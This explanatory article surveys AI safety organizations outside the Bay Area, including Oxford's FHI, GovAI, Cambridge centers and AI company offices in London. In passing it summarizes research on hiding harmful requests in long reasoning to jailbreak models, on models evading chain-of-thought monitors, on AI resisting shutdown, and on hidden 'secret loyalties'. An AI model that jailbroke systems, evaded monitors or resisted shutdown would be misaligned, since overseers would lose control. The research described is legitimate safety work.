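# London, Oxford and Other Centers of AI Safety Work Outside the Bay Area

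## How AI safety work came to gather in Berkeley

AI safety is research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including the harm that could follow if people lost control of them. AI governance, one part of the field, deals with laws, institutions and company practices, and most of the rest is technical work on the systems themselves. Until the early 2020s, people who wanted to do this work tended to end up in Berkeley, California, or nearby San Francisco. The Bay Area, which includes both cities, Palo Alto and the surrounding towns, was the field's main hub, with enough employers, shared offices and events for a person to build a career without leaving. Since then, London, Oxford, Washington, Boston and some smaller cities have gained their own safety organizations, and the British government runs a research institute on the subject in London.

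Many of the field's early workers came from two overlapping movements, the rationalist community and effective altruism (EA). The rationalist community grew up around the website LessWrong, where the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and others discussed how to reason well, and around its readers' meetups. Yudkowsky also argued that a machine much smarter than people could wipe them out, so LessWrong readers encountered this concern early. EA tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Many of its members decided that preventing an AI catastrophe was one of those ways, and EA donors became a main source of the field's money.

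AI safety work had no particular tie to California at first. The Future of Humanity Institute opened at Oxford University in 2005, and the AI company DeepMind started in London in 2010. Yudkowsky's organization, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), began in Georgia in 2000 as the Singularity Institute. It moved west in February 2005, according to LessWrong's *The SF Bay Area*. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, was based in New York until it moved to San Francisco in early 2013.

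### Donors first, AI companies later

GiveWell brought the money, though nobody could have foreseen that when it moved with five full-time employees. In its review of the previous year, GiveWell (2013) reported that it now shared an office with Good Ventures, the new foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, which had given $2 million to GiveWell's top charities in 2012. GiveWell also had a side project, GiveWell Labs, which researched causes beyond its usual charities. In *Update on GiveWell's Plans for 2013*, Karnofsky (2013) discussed how much staff time to move from the usual work to the new causes. GiveWell Labs grew into Open Philanthropy, which took the name Coefficient Giving in late 2025 and is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety.

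So by the middle of the 2010s the biggest donor and the oldest safety organization were located near each other, and new funding tended to go to groups nearby. In 2016 Open Philanthropy committed $5,555,550 over five years to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI at UC Berkeley under the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) argued that an academic center would help establish AI safety as a research field and make it easier for researchers to enter.

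The frontier labs, which train the most capable AI models, came later. OpenAI started in San Francisco at the end of 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. They came too late to explain why MIRI or GiveWell arrived, but they do much to explain why leaving became harder. A safety researcher in Berkeley could now meet the people building the systems and go to work for them. *Say nay to the Bay as the default* argued in 2022 for centering American EA on the East Coast, but made an exception for people working on AI, who it said should stay. One reader objected even to this exception, pointing out that DeepMind was mostly in London and that Google had researchers at many sites. That was a fair point about AI research in general, but a weaker one for anyone who hoped to influence OpenAI and Anthropic in particular.

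### Why a small field clusters

Economists' standard explanation of why firms in one trade settle close together, even when rents are high, goes back to Alfred Marshall, who gave three causes in 1890. Workers and employers find each other more easily in a large local labor market, firms can share specialized suppliers, and ideas spread between people who meet. Economists call these gains agglomeration economies.

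The three causes don't matter equally. Boeri and Silva (2026), in *Marshall at the times of Marshall*, measured them for Britain between 1851 and 1911, using census records of business owners and workers, patents, and tables of what industries bought from one another. They looked at which pairs of industries tended to locate together, and whether shared workers, shared suppliers or similar technology best predicted this. They found that labor and ideas mattered a good deal but suppliers only a little. Earlier research of the same design, though, found that all three matter in the modern American economy and that labor matters most.

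The labor argument is stronger for AI safety, a field of a few hundred people in 2022, than for a profession like accountancy. Any large city has enough accounting firms that an accountant who loses a job can find another without moving. When a profession has only a few dozen employers, many with fewer than twenty staff and dependent on the next grant, hardly more than one or two cities in the world can offer the same security. *Location Discussion Takeaways* was written in November 2020 by a MIRI employee who had worked at four rationalist or EA organizations, as had Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong. It credits this to the "critical mass of rationalists in the area." The mechanism is plausible, though two careers are weak evidence for it.

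The ordinary technology industry also helped. A programmer who tried safety work and disliked it could take a well-paid job a few miles away and keep the same friends, so trying it was less risky than in a town with one safety employer. This also helped recruiters. One participant in the discussion under *The rationalist community's location problem* (2020) said that MIRI would find it easier to attract a top programmer to the Bay Area than to Montevideo, Blackpool or Phoenix.

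In a field this small, specialized services were mostly buildings and the people who ran them. Lightcone Infrastructure, which grew out of the LessWrong team, opened a shared office in Berkeley in August 2021. In *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, Habryka put the rent at $70,000 a month, food and drink at about $35,000 and contractors at about $5,000. Over a hundred people had more or less permanent access, so the office cost roughly $1,100 a month per person, excluding Lightcone's own staff time. Habryka thought the rent was about one and a half times what it needed to be, because Lightcone had started in a WeWork so it could open within three weeks. FAR AI, AI Impacts and Encultured had their main offices there. Including guests and partygoers, 500 to 600 people used the office before it closed in March 2023.

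The other large office, Constellation, is still open. Redwood Research, a Berkeley nonprofit that does technical safety research, created it "to foster knowledge-sharing and collaboration" between organizations, and people from MIRI, the Alignment Research Center and Open Philanthropy worked there from early on. By June 2023, when Open Philanthropy made a $3 million grant toward the space, staff from roughly 20 organizations were using it, according to the funder's *Constellation — Coworking Space*. Constellation is now a separate institute. It runs fellowships and an incubator for new organizations, supports the fellowship programs of Anthropic and OpenAI, and employs an executive chef and an IT specialist, which a four-person research group could not do alone. Constellation said in a job advertisement that more than 200 people come through each week. Some of its staff came from England.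 Constellation lists a co-leader of its research programs who used to work at the UK AI Security Institute, the government body in London, and a program manager who ran a safety organization in Cambridge.

### What people learned from sitting near each other

Marshall's third cause, the spread of ideas, is the one people in Berkeley talked about most and the hardest to measure. The best evidence comes from the neighboring technology industry. In *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, Moretti (2021) followed 109,846 inventors over time and found that those who moved to a city with a large cluster in their own field went on to produce more and better patents. The ten largest American clusters in computer science held 69 percent of the country's inventors in that field. By this standard, it is not unusual for a small computing field to have most of its people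 in one or two places.

In *The Returns to Face-to-Face Interactions* (2022), Atkin, Chen and Popov tested whether meetings between employees of different Silicon Valley firms led those firms to cite each other's work more. They identified the meetings using location data from 425,000 phones, a figure reported by UCLA Anderson Review. Because firms arrange meetings with people they already want to learn from, the economists needed to isolate the meetings that happened by chance. To do this, they looked at whether employees of neighboring businesses in unconnected industries also met often, since geography was the likely reason for those meetings. The chance meetings still led to substantially more citations.

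Neither result applies directly to AI safety, because its researchers seldom file patents and much of the early work never reached a journal. The second difference probably made physical presence more valuable, since a newcomer elsewhere had less to read. One LessWrong member, quoted in the site's history of the Bay Area, felt that in-person discussion had "far outstripped" the blog posts. *Location Discussion Takeaways* gives an example of a chance acquaintance that mattered: Habryka would probably not have started the rebuilt LessWrong of 2017 if he hadn't known another member, Vaniver, socially. Both had come to the Bay Area because MIRI and its sister organization were there.

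Some evidence against this theory comes from the people who ran the office. Explaining the closure to the office's users, Habryka's colleague Ben Pace wrote that he had seen few new collaborations there except between people who already had a long history together. Many researchers had told Habryka that they thought more clearly away from Berkeley, though he wasn't sure that their output showed it. Both men were by then arguing for closing the office, and they had no second office to compare it with. Still, having a hundred safety researchers share an office for a year and a half did less than the theory would suggest.

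Pace also said that good standing in the EA world had come to dominate his choices about whom to let into Lightcone's office, and that major funding from Open Philanthropy or FTX was one sign of it. (FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder gave heavily to EA causes until it collapsed in November 2022.) So a grant helped a researcher get a desk, and a desk probably helped with the next grant, particularly at Constellation, where some Open Philanthropy staff worked. Someone in Prague or Melbourne had neither advantage. Habryka worried that his office had made the "inner circle dynamics" of the Bay Area worse.

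Lightcone Infrastructure's later venue, Lighthaven, is a campus of seven buildings in Berkeley that it renovated and rents out for retreats, conferences and training programs. It charges less for projects it thinks are good for the world. Only 10 to 20 people work there permanently. Habryka thinks charging money made the social side less strange.

### The Bay Area around 2022

By the end of 2022 the organizations that mattered most to the field in the Bay Area were these:

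| Organization | Began | Work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MIRI | 2000, in the Bay Area from 2005 | Theory of how to control AI more capable than people |
| Open Philanthropy | 2011, as GiveWell Labs | Grants |
| Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) | 2012 | Workshops on reasoning |
| AI Impacts | 2014 | Forecasts and history of AI progress |
| OpenAI | 2015 | Frontier lab |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | 2016 | University research |
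| Lightcone Infrastructure | 2017 as the LessWrong team, renamed 2021 | LessWrong, offices, later Lighthaven |
| Anthropic | 2021 | Frontier lab |
| Redwood Research | 2021 | Technical research; Constellation |
| Alignment Research Center | 2021 | Theory; tests of AI models |
| FAR AI | 2022 | Technical research |

Most of the nonprofits were in or near Berkeley, and the two companies were in San Francisco. *An EA's guide to Berkeley and the Bay* describes the same divide socially, with technical safety people in Berkeley and a broader, more professional crowd in San Francisco.

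Active encouragement also drew people to the Bay Area. *One hub, or many?* (2020) recalls a guiding idea, held for years, that good things would happen if enough good people and organizations gathered there. It also recalls a claim, repeated for years, that groups elsewhere withered as their best members left. In CFAR's 2017 survey of its workshop participants, 29 percent of those whose expected impact CFAR judged to have increased said they had moved to the Bay Area because of CFAR, compared with 7 percent of the others.

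In 2020 the pandemic made work remote, leases ended, and most of the rationalist group houses moved or dissolved. MIRI considered leaving for the Toronto area or rural New Hampshire. *Location Discussion Takeaways* estimated that the local rationalist community had numbered 400 or more before the pandemic, based on about 38 group houses with five people each and a guess that half the community lived in them. When its author and some housemates went through everyone they knew, they could think of only five who might follow MIRI to New Hampshire. The author disliked living in the Bay Area and would have chosen Oxford if the whole community could be moved at will, but recommended staying put. MIRI later looked at Bellingham, Washington, and according to a commenter on *Say nay to the Bay as the default*, it quietly gave up because the established community was too important to lose. Anyone who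 moved alone would lose their colleagues, and nobody could get several hundred people to agree on one destination.

Individual organizations could still leave the Bay Area. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to effective altruists, moved there in 2016 and, according to LessWrong, was back in Britain by 2019.

### What would count as a reversal

People who say the concentration in Berkeley has been reversed may mean any of several things, and evidence for one can be poor evidence for another.

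In the simplest case, the share of paid AI safety workers who live in the Bay Area falls. This can happen even while their number there grows quickly.

The Bay Area's share falls if the rest of the world combined grows faster than it does, but faster growth in a single city doesn't necessarily reduce that share. In an invented example, the Bay Area grows from 300 people to 600, London from 50 to 150, and all other places from 150 to 250. London triples while the Bay Area only doubles, but the Bay Area's share stays at 60 percent and its lead over London widens from 250 people to 450. A growth rate should therefore be given with its starting number.

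The last test is where people approve grants, set research plans, and decide whether a company trains or releases a model. A headcount may not show this. If a San Francisco company hires a hundred safety researchers in London, London does better on the other two tests, but the research plan may still come from San Francisco.

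## Oxford and Cambridge: research institutes inside universities

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) opened at Oxford in 2005 as a three-year project under the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom. It lasted nearly nineteen years and gave AI safety many of its ideas and people. Oxford University closed it on April 16, 2024. Its largest team, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), had already left the university and moved out of the city a year after the closure. Much of this happened because of how Oxford used donors' money to create jobs.

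### From a gift to a job

The founding money came from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who gave Oxford over £70 million. The journalist Tom Ough describes in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* how Bostrom heard that Martin planned to fund research about the future and made his case to the university's development office. A small part of the gift went to FHI.

The university holds a gift like this, and a faculty, in FHI's case Philosophy, employs the researchers under its own rules. Appointment panels included outside faculty members, who expected candidates to have done work that other academics would recognize. Pay followed Oxford's scales. Dismissing anyone was nearly impossible, so FHI offered contracts of two or three years and renewed perhaps 30 percent of them, according to Anders Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). Sandberg, who worked there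 from 2006, thought the short contracts let FHI take chances on unusual people. But FHI could rarely hire senior researchers whose discipline belonged to another faculty, which was awkward for an institute meant to mix disciplines.

In return, FHI got the Oxford name. The idea that machines might end humanity sounded eccentric in 2005, and people probably took it more seriously from an Oxford institute than they would have from a website.

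Early on, FHI had little money, and its three salaried researchers besides Bostrom spent part of their time on projects that brought in funding, such as a European study of human enhancement. Up to 2016, about 60 percent of the funding came from Martin's school at Oxford and 20 percent from private donors. The remaining 20 percent came from Amlin, a reinsurance company that wanted to know whether it was dangerous for the whole industry to rely on the same catastrophe models.

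Open Philanthropy changed this with grants of £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The second was roughly three times what Martin's school, Amlin and private donors had given in FHI's first eleven years, and it came with few conditions. FHI grew to about 40 staff just before the pandemic. But much of the 2018 grant went unspent, because the faculty had little capacity to process new hires and later stopped hiring.

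### The ideas

FHI mainly studied existential risk, the risk that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses its long-term potential. Part of its work was to show that academics could study this at all. For example, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall estimated an upper limit on how often natural hazards could wipe out a species like ours. If asteroids and volcanoes did so frequently, humanity would be unlikely to have survived as long as it has. This argument needs care because nobody would be around to observe the record if humanity had died out earlier, and FHI researchers spent years on this problem. They concluded that most of the danger comes from human activity.

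AI gradually became FHI's main focus. In 2009 Bostrom began a book about existential risks in general, but the chapter on AI kept growing until it became *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the new company DeepMind, spoke at FHI's January 2011 conference on machine intelligence. FHI hired its first technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012. Later staff did experimental work. After leaving FHI, Jan Leike helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Owain Evans helped build a widely used test of whether models give truthful answers.

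Some of what later drew people to Berkeley also began in Oxford. FHI helped start the blog Overcoming Bias in November 2006, and LessWrong grew out of it. Ord, a senior researcher at FHI, helped found effective altruism. In 2021, the year Lightcone opened its Berkeley office, FHI moved into Trajan House, a converted school building on the edge of Oxford that it shared with the Centre for Effective Altruism and similar nonprofits. The layout encouraged people from different organizations to mix over lunch. University rules barred FHI's staff from using the building's nap room.

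### The dispute with the Faculty of Philosophy

By then the relationship with the faculty was in serious trouble. Getting one small grant into FHI's account, after both the funder and the university had approved it, had meant reading and writing 308 emails. FHI's administrators made that amount of work a unit and called it "the Oxford". In 2020 the faculty froze fundraising and hiring, though it sometimes negotiated exceptions. Jan Kulveit, who had led a Covid forecasting project at FHI, found a philanthropist willing to pay for worldwide forecasts. The university found the grant too hard to accept because it would have paid for outside software engineers, so the expansion never happened. Every former staff member Ough spoke to believed that the faculty meant the restrictions to throttle FHI.

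The university has said little in reply. It told Ough that it regularly considers "the best structures" for its research and had decided to close FHI after doing so. In a statement included in Cherwell's *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, it called the decision difficult and thanked the research team for an important contribution. Chris Timpson, who became chair of the faculty in 2018, turned down Ough's request for an interview. Bostrom says the university told him it lacked the operational capacity to manage FHI.

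The best evidence for the faculty's side comes from people who worked at FHI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who ran its administration from 2011, has said that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative." When he arrived, his colleagues regarded the faculty's head administrator as a petty tyrant. Ó hÉigeartaigh began meeting him monthly and found that FHI could do nearly everything it wanted if it followed the right procedure. Many of the offenses were small. Staff used Gmail instead of the university's email and traveled without risk assessments, and the faculty once had to keep paying for a guest's SIM card that nobody at FHI had canceled.

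Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had designed FHI's two-year program for young researchers, resigned in August 2021. In his resignation letter, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but criticized his management, writing that Bostrom delegated badly and put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Someone passed the letter to the faculty, and Bostrom estimates that this set FHI back by about a year. Sandberg concedes much of the criticism, writing that FHI "did not invest enough in university politics" and kept its informal habits for too long as it grew.

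The scandals that outsiders associate with FHI came after the freeze began in 2020, so they cannot have caused it, though they may have made a rescue harder. In the summer of 2022, FHI staff traveled back and forth to the Bahamas, where FTX's founder was planning large gifts. FTX collapsed that autumn. In January 2023, Bostrom published and apologized for a racist email he had written in 1996. The philosopher Émile Torres, who had found the email, called FHI's ideas a "noxious ideology." The university suspended Bostrom, investigated, and told him in August that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere. It also told him that the email played no part in FHI's closure.

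A better explanation is that FHI grew very quickly inside a philosophy faculty with different priorities. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that philosophers valued much-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world." The faculty could tolerate that difference while FHI had a handful of researchers. By 2019 the faculty was responsible for dozens of people on short contracts, most of whom were not philosophers, under a director who wanted to hire quickly. In a comment quoted in *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, Sandberg compares Oxford to a coral reef full of holes where odd fish can live, and says FHI grew too big for its hole.

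FHI's senior staff discussed leaving the philosophy faculty to join a college, move to the physics faculty or become independent, but they valued the connection with Oxford and none of the plans succeeded. Bostrom now wishes he had closed the institute himself in 2019 or 2020. In late 2023 the philosophy faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher at FHI, learned of the closure the following March from a university IT worker who asked him to return his computer.

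### GovAI leaves the university, then the city

GovAI succeeded a research group founded at Yale in 2016 and a program that the political scientist Allan Dafoe set up at FHI in 2017. It took its present name in 2018. Three years later DeepMind offered Dafoe a senior job. In announcing its departure from Oxford, GovAI explained that the university had told Dafoe he could not hold both posts, and that GovAI's status as an Oxford center depended on his holding one there. Sandberg writes instead that the team left to escape the faculty's restrictions. Both accounts are probably right. Dafoe's new job forced the decision, but GovAI had already been considering independence because it would mean much less administration, and most of its members worked at other universities, companies and think tanks.

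It also created a conflict of interest. Dafoe at first planned to stay on as co-leader, and one reader of the announcement asked how a DeepMind employee could help direct research on whether governments should regulate companies like DeepMind. GovAI published a policy on such conflicts and said it did not accept money from private companies. When it relaunched as a nonprofit, Ben Garfinkel was acting director and Dafoe was president, an advisory role.

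The new nonprofit, GovAI, still shared Trajan House with FHI. Its jobs left Oxford in April 2025, when it moved its UK office to King's Cross, the part of London where Google DeepMind has its headquarters. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists easier access to people in government, industry and research as a main benefit of the move. GovAI grew from about 30 full-time staff to 40 that year, including visiting researchers, and its spending nearly doubled to $11.9 million. About 60 percent went on staff costs, which include payments to participants in its fellowships, and 20 percent on premises and equipment, including fitting out the new office. Coefficient Giving was among its main funders and, under its old name of Open Philanthropy, had been among FHI's.

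GovAI tries to answer questions that a government or an AI company has to decide. In December 2025 its researcher Luca Righetti published a method for turning test results about a model's biological abilities into an estimate of risk. He assumed that AI made an extra 10 percent of science and engineering graduates able to produce a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack. He estimated that the yearly chance of a lone attacker starting an epidemic might then rise from 0.15 percent to 1 percent, adding about 12,000 expected deaths a year. Six specialists and five experienced forecasters reached similar median figures, but with wide uncertainty. The numbers depend heavily on judgment, though a regulator can see which assumption to dispute. Markus Anderljung, GovAI's director of policy and research, was a vice-chair in the drafting of the European Union's code of practice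 for the most capable AI models.

GovAI's move to London is part of a wider shift toward the places where officials work. It also planned to open a Washington office in 2026 and to make more of its research relevant to American policymakers.

### What is left in Oxford

Ough mentions the Global Priorities Institute as a comparable organization that had survived the same faculty, being "less zany" than FHI and more recognizably academic. It closed too, at the end of July 2025, and has published no reason on its closing page. Founded in 2018, it studied how to do the most good, mainly through philosophy and economics, and some of its work directly concerned AI. The philosopher Elliott Thornley worked on how to build an AI agent that would not resist being switched off. He proposes giving the agent preferences only between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time. It can then prefer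 doing a task well to doing it badly, but it has no preference for a longer run over a shorter one, and so no reason to give anything up to avoid shutdown. The proposal leaves open whether training can reliably produce such an agent, which Thornley and four co-authors began testing in simple artificial agents.

The main university group is now the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI). It belongs to the school founded with James Martin's money, not to the philosophy faculty. Its director, Robert Trager, used to lead a team at GovAI, and Ord is a senior researcher. According to Good Ventures' *University of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative* (2025), Open Philanthropy awarded AIGI £4,251,555 over four years for a program in technical AI governance, which is technical work that helps governments and companies apply rules to AI. The money supports graduate students, postdoctoral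 researchers and visiting faculty. Universities have long employed such people for fixed terms, so this grant may suit Oxford better than the one FHI could not spend.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative had added seven doctoral students and two postdoctoral researchers by November 2025 and taken an additional office on Broad Street, according to its *AIGI Autumn Newsletter* (2025). One of its reports examined how countries could check that others were keeping to an agreement on AI. In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, its researchers attacked models that reason at length before answering. They hid a harmful request in long, harmless puzzle-solving and got four then-current models to comply in 94 to 100 percent of attempts. This undercut the hope that more reasoning would make models better at refusing.

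Much of AIGI's work depends on people elsewhere. *Open problems in frontier AI risk management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) has 29 authors, many of them from other institutions. The April 2026 report *The Role of Investors in AI Governance* drew on six roundtables with 62 institutional investors from 12 countries. AIGI is also training 15 to 20 social scientists in AI governance, mostly online.

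Oxford's machine learning researchers do safety work in the science departments. Fazl Barez of AIGI taught a course on AI safety and alignment in Engineering Science that drew a larger audience than expected. In Computer Science, Yarin Gal's group developed a way to detect answers that a language model has made up. The method samples several answers to the same question and groups them by meaning. If the meanings vary widely, the answer is probably unreliable.

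Forethought, an independent nonprofit, comes closest to FHI's old style of research and describes its work as similar to FHI's. William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, gave up an associate professorship at Oxford to work there. An earlier Forethought Foundation, which he also founded, closed in 2024. His colleague Tom Davidson studies how fast AI could speed up its own development and how a small group might use AI to seize power. Forethought also helps AI companies look for "secret loyalties", meaning hidden training that makes a model serve one person's interests. It says that it advises company staff on risks like these, and that 80,000 Hours used its research in ranking the world's most important problems. In both cases, the influence it claims is on people who already share many of its concerns. In *A personal take on why you should work at Forethought (maybe)*, a staff member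 who was its only full-time employee in the Bay Area worries that it is "a bit of an echo chamber" and that the work can feel like writing Google Docs without a clear prospect of results.

Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI recently moved into a new humanities building paid for by £185 million in gifts from the American financier Stephen Schwarzman, a sum that covers far more than AI research. The institute has worked on problems in how people use AI now, such as chatbots in social care and copyright for artists. Little of its work deals with loss of control, so counting it as a replacement for FHI would exaggerate how much safety work Oxford has kept.

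### Cambridge

Cambridge's institutes began with help from Oxford. The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in 2012. Ó hÉigeartaigh helped set it up while still at FHI and became its first executive director. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence followed in 2016, with a £10 million grant and Oxford as a partner. CSER studies several kinds of catastrophe, including pandemics, while the Leverhulme Centre studies AI from the humanities as well as the sciences.

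Ó hÉigeartaigh, now a research professor at Cambridge, directs a program on the future of AI at the Leverhulme Centre. He had less freedom at Cambridge than Bostrom had at FHI, because he was far from being a professor when he started and CSER already had a board of senior professors who mostly worked on other subjects. He now thinks that if he had wanted to carry out his own vision, he should have stayed in research longer and started something smaller. Cambridge's two centers have outlasted FHI, but Oliver Habryka of LessWrong has argued that Bostrom's refusal to compromise produced better work than Cambridge's path did. Ó hÉigeartaigh disputes this, and thinks FHI could have kept its intellectual independence while giving way on paperwork.

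Their influence has often come through joint policy work. Haydn Belfield and Jess Whittlestone of Cambridge wrote *Future Proof* (2021), on Britain's resilience to extreme risks, with Ord and others. A government minister mentioned it favorably in a speech. Technical AI safety has had a weaker base at Cambridge, where David Krueger led a group in the engineering department before moving to Montreal.

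Newcomers to AI safety in Cambridge now often start at organizations outside the university's departments. Meridian runs a shared office for safety researchers in the city, and the ERA fellowship pays people early in their careers to spend about two months on a supervised project. Both benefit from being near Cambridge students and academics, and neither needs a faculty's permission to hire.

### Oxford as a supplier of people

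Oxford is a smaller center than it was in 2019, measured by its organizations. FHI's 40 posts and the Global Priorities Institute are gone, and GovAI has grown mostly elsewhere. AIGI is expanding, but from a smaller base. The Open Philanthropy grant gives its technical program about $1.4 million a year, while GovAI spent $11.9 million in 2025. AIGI has other funding, but probably not enough to make up the difference.

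London has benefited most from people and groups leaving Oxford. It gained GovAI's office, and Dafoe joined DeepMind. Jade Leung, who was on Dafoe's team at FHI in 2017, became chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute. Others from Oxford went further away, Leike to OpenAI and then Anthropic in San Francisco, and Sandberg to a new research center in Stockholm. Of the 14 placements that the Global Priorities Institute lists for its trainee economists, nine were at American universities, two at the London School of Economics and one at Oxford.

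People also move from London to Oxford. Davidson worked at the UK AI Security Institute before joining Forethought. Ord works at AIGI and sits on GovAI's board. London is about an hour away by train, so a researcher can live in one city and take part in work in the other. Oxford still produces original research, mostly at AIGI and Forethought, but a new Oxford PhD who wants a job in AI safety will find most of the nearby employers in London.

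## AI company laboratories in London

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic are gathering in or near King's Cross, where GovAI moved in 2025. A company office can sustain a hub because it pays people for years without requiring them to win new grants, and it can sponsor visas for researchers from abroad. Senior staff also train newcomers, some of whom never work for the company, and people who leave may join other safety organizations nearby or start new ones. But most people in these offices do general research, engineering or sales, so a large new office may add few safety researchers. The companies announce their total staff far more often than their safety staff.

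### Google DeepMind

DeepMind's founders were already interested in the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, when they started the company in 2010. Rohin Shah, who leads its AGI safety team, argues in *AGI Safety and Alignment Google DeepMind is hiring* (2025) that this interest was sincere, because hardly anyone outside FHI and MIRI worked on the problem in 2010 and being associated with it could only hurt a new company. This is a good argument about the founders, but it applies less to Google, which bought DeepMind in 2014.

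Google has funded an AGI safety team since 2016. Shah had only skimmed Open Philanthropy's list of grants, and he wasn't sure whether the organization had spent more on technical AGI safety than Google had spent on this team. Even if they had spent about the same amount, Google would be one of the field's main funders.

The team grew by 39 percent in 2023 and by another 37 percent in the first part of 2024, according to *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (2024). When a reader asked how many people that meant, the answer was 30 to 50, depending on where one drew the team's boundary. These figures imply that the team had about 20 people at the start of 2023. The count excluded staff who work on present-day harms or on making models resist attacks.

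In 2024 the AGI safety team did much of Google's work on severe risks from its most capable models, but *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) describes that work as now spread across "a huge number of teams across Google." Google's security staff, for example, now help monitor the AI agents the company uses internally. The summary gives no new headcount. Google DeepMind employs around 2,000 people in Britain, according to City AM's *OpenAI backs London with hub expansion and new roles*, so the AGI safety team is probably a few percent of them at most.

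Some of Google DeepMind's safety team is outside London. In an 80,000 Hours interview, *Rohin Shah on AGI safety*, Shah said that the company as a whole was "pretty evenly split between London and the Bay Area." The interview was published in June 2026 but seems to date from late 2025. He said the safety team had historically been in London and its focus was still there, but it was expanding into the Bay Area. It was also hiring quite a bit less than Anthropic and OpenAI. By July 2026 the team was recruiting in both countries, and Farquhar and Shah (2026) told applicants in *We're hiring! (July 2026)* that most people would be most productive in San Francisco or London.

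Much of the team's recent work concerns a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Models sometimes give reasons that had nothing to do with their answers, so many researchers had dismissed this text as unreliable. Shah's team replied that this mostly happens on easy tasks. Current models can take only a limited number of reasoning steps in a row without writing them down, so on a hard task they have to use the text as working memory. A monitor that reads the text then has a fair chance of catching a harmful plan, if the plan takes hard reasoning and the model still writes in language people understand. The team tested this argument and found that models struggled to evade monitors on such tasks.

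Shah's median guess was that this kind of monitoring would remain useful for four or five years. To prepare for losing it, the team is treating AI agents as employees who might be disloyal. Each agent gets its own identity and only the permissions it needs. It also has to justify each request in writing, which gives investigators a record to check if it lied.

### People the team trains

The team has a large influence on the field for its size. In the year before February 2025, about ten of its members supervised some 50 outside researchers, who produced about 25 papers. Shah steers projects that don't need Google's best models or computing power toward outsiders. The team advised on more than 70 pieces of outside work in the two years to July 2026.

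Many of the people it advised now work full-time on safety. Farquhar and Shah say some are at Google DeepMind and many others are at Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute. A newcomer in London can therefore learn from a senior DeepMind researcher and take a job at another organization in the city. It's unclear how often this happens, since researchers can advise by video, and Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters in San Francisco.

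### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI announced in February 2026 that London would become its largest research hub outside San Francisco. It had about 30 researchers there and declined to say how many it would add or how much it would spend, according to Tech.eu's *OpenAI to establish London as biggest research hub outside the US* (2026). OpenAI could keep this promise with a fairly small group, since London only has to be larger than its other research offices outside San Francisco.

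Two months later OpenAI took its first permanent London office, an 88,500-square-foot space in King's Cross with room for 544 people. It should open in 2027. Tech.eu's *OpenAI to move to first permanent London office* put the company's London staff at about 200, including people in customer support, policy, marketing and sales. Only about 15 percent of the total were researchers. Days before taking the office, OpenAI had paused its main data center project in Britain, citing energy costs and regulation, but a research office needs much less electricity than a data center.

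OpenAI has not published how many of its London researchers work on safety. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, said staff there would "own key components" of its most advanced research, including work on safe model development. Particle.news' *OpenAI Elevates London to Its Biggest Research Hub Outside the U.S* lists the planned work as safety, reliability and performance evaluation. Only the first is clearly AI safety, because a company also needs reliable, well-tested models if it is to sell them. The same London group has contributed to OpenAI's coding assistant, Codex, and to GPT-5.2, one of its general models. Safety researchers are therefore probably a minority of the 30.

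Anthropic opened its London office in 2023. In April 2026, when it had more than 200 employees in the city, it announced a move to a 158,000-square-foot space at Regent's Place with room for about 800 people. Mobile World Live's *Anthropic unveils large London office expansion* (2026), citing a LinkedIn post by Anthropic's regional head, Pip White, reported that the employees included around 60 AI safety researchers. IT Channel Oxygen's *All aboard Claude* (2026), published the same day, gave the same number but called them "AI researchers." The first description is probably closer to what White wrote, since that article cites her post. If the second is right, 60 is only an upper limit on the number of safety researchers.

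White gave both commercial and safety reasons for the expansion. She said that large European businesses were choosing Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and that the company was "scaling to match." She also praised British institutions that understand "what's at stake with AI safety." The hedge fund company Man Group is a customer, and a British government department was piloting an assistant built on Claude. Some of the new desks will certainly go to sales and customer support staff.

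| Company | All staff | Researchers | Safety researchers | New office |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind | About 2,000 in Britain | No figure | 30 to 50 in August 2024, including any outside London | None announced here |
| OpenAI | About 200 in London | About 30 | No figure | 544 people, due in 2027 |
| Anthropic | More than 200 in London | At least 60 | About 60, by one report | About 800 people |

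These figures suggest that the three companies have very roughly a hundred safety researchers in London, out of about 2,400 employees. The estimate could easily be wrong by several dozen, because DeepMind's count is old and each company decides for itself what counts as safety research.

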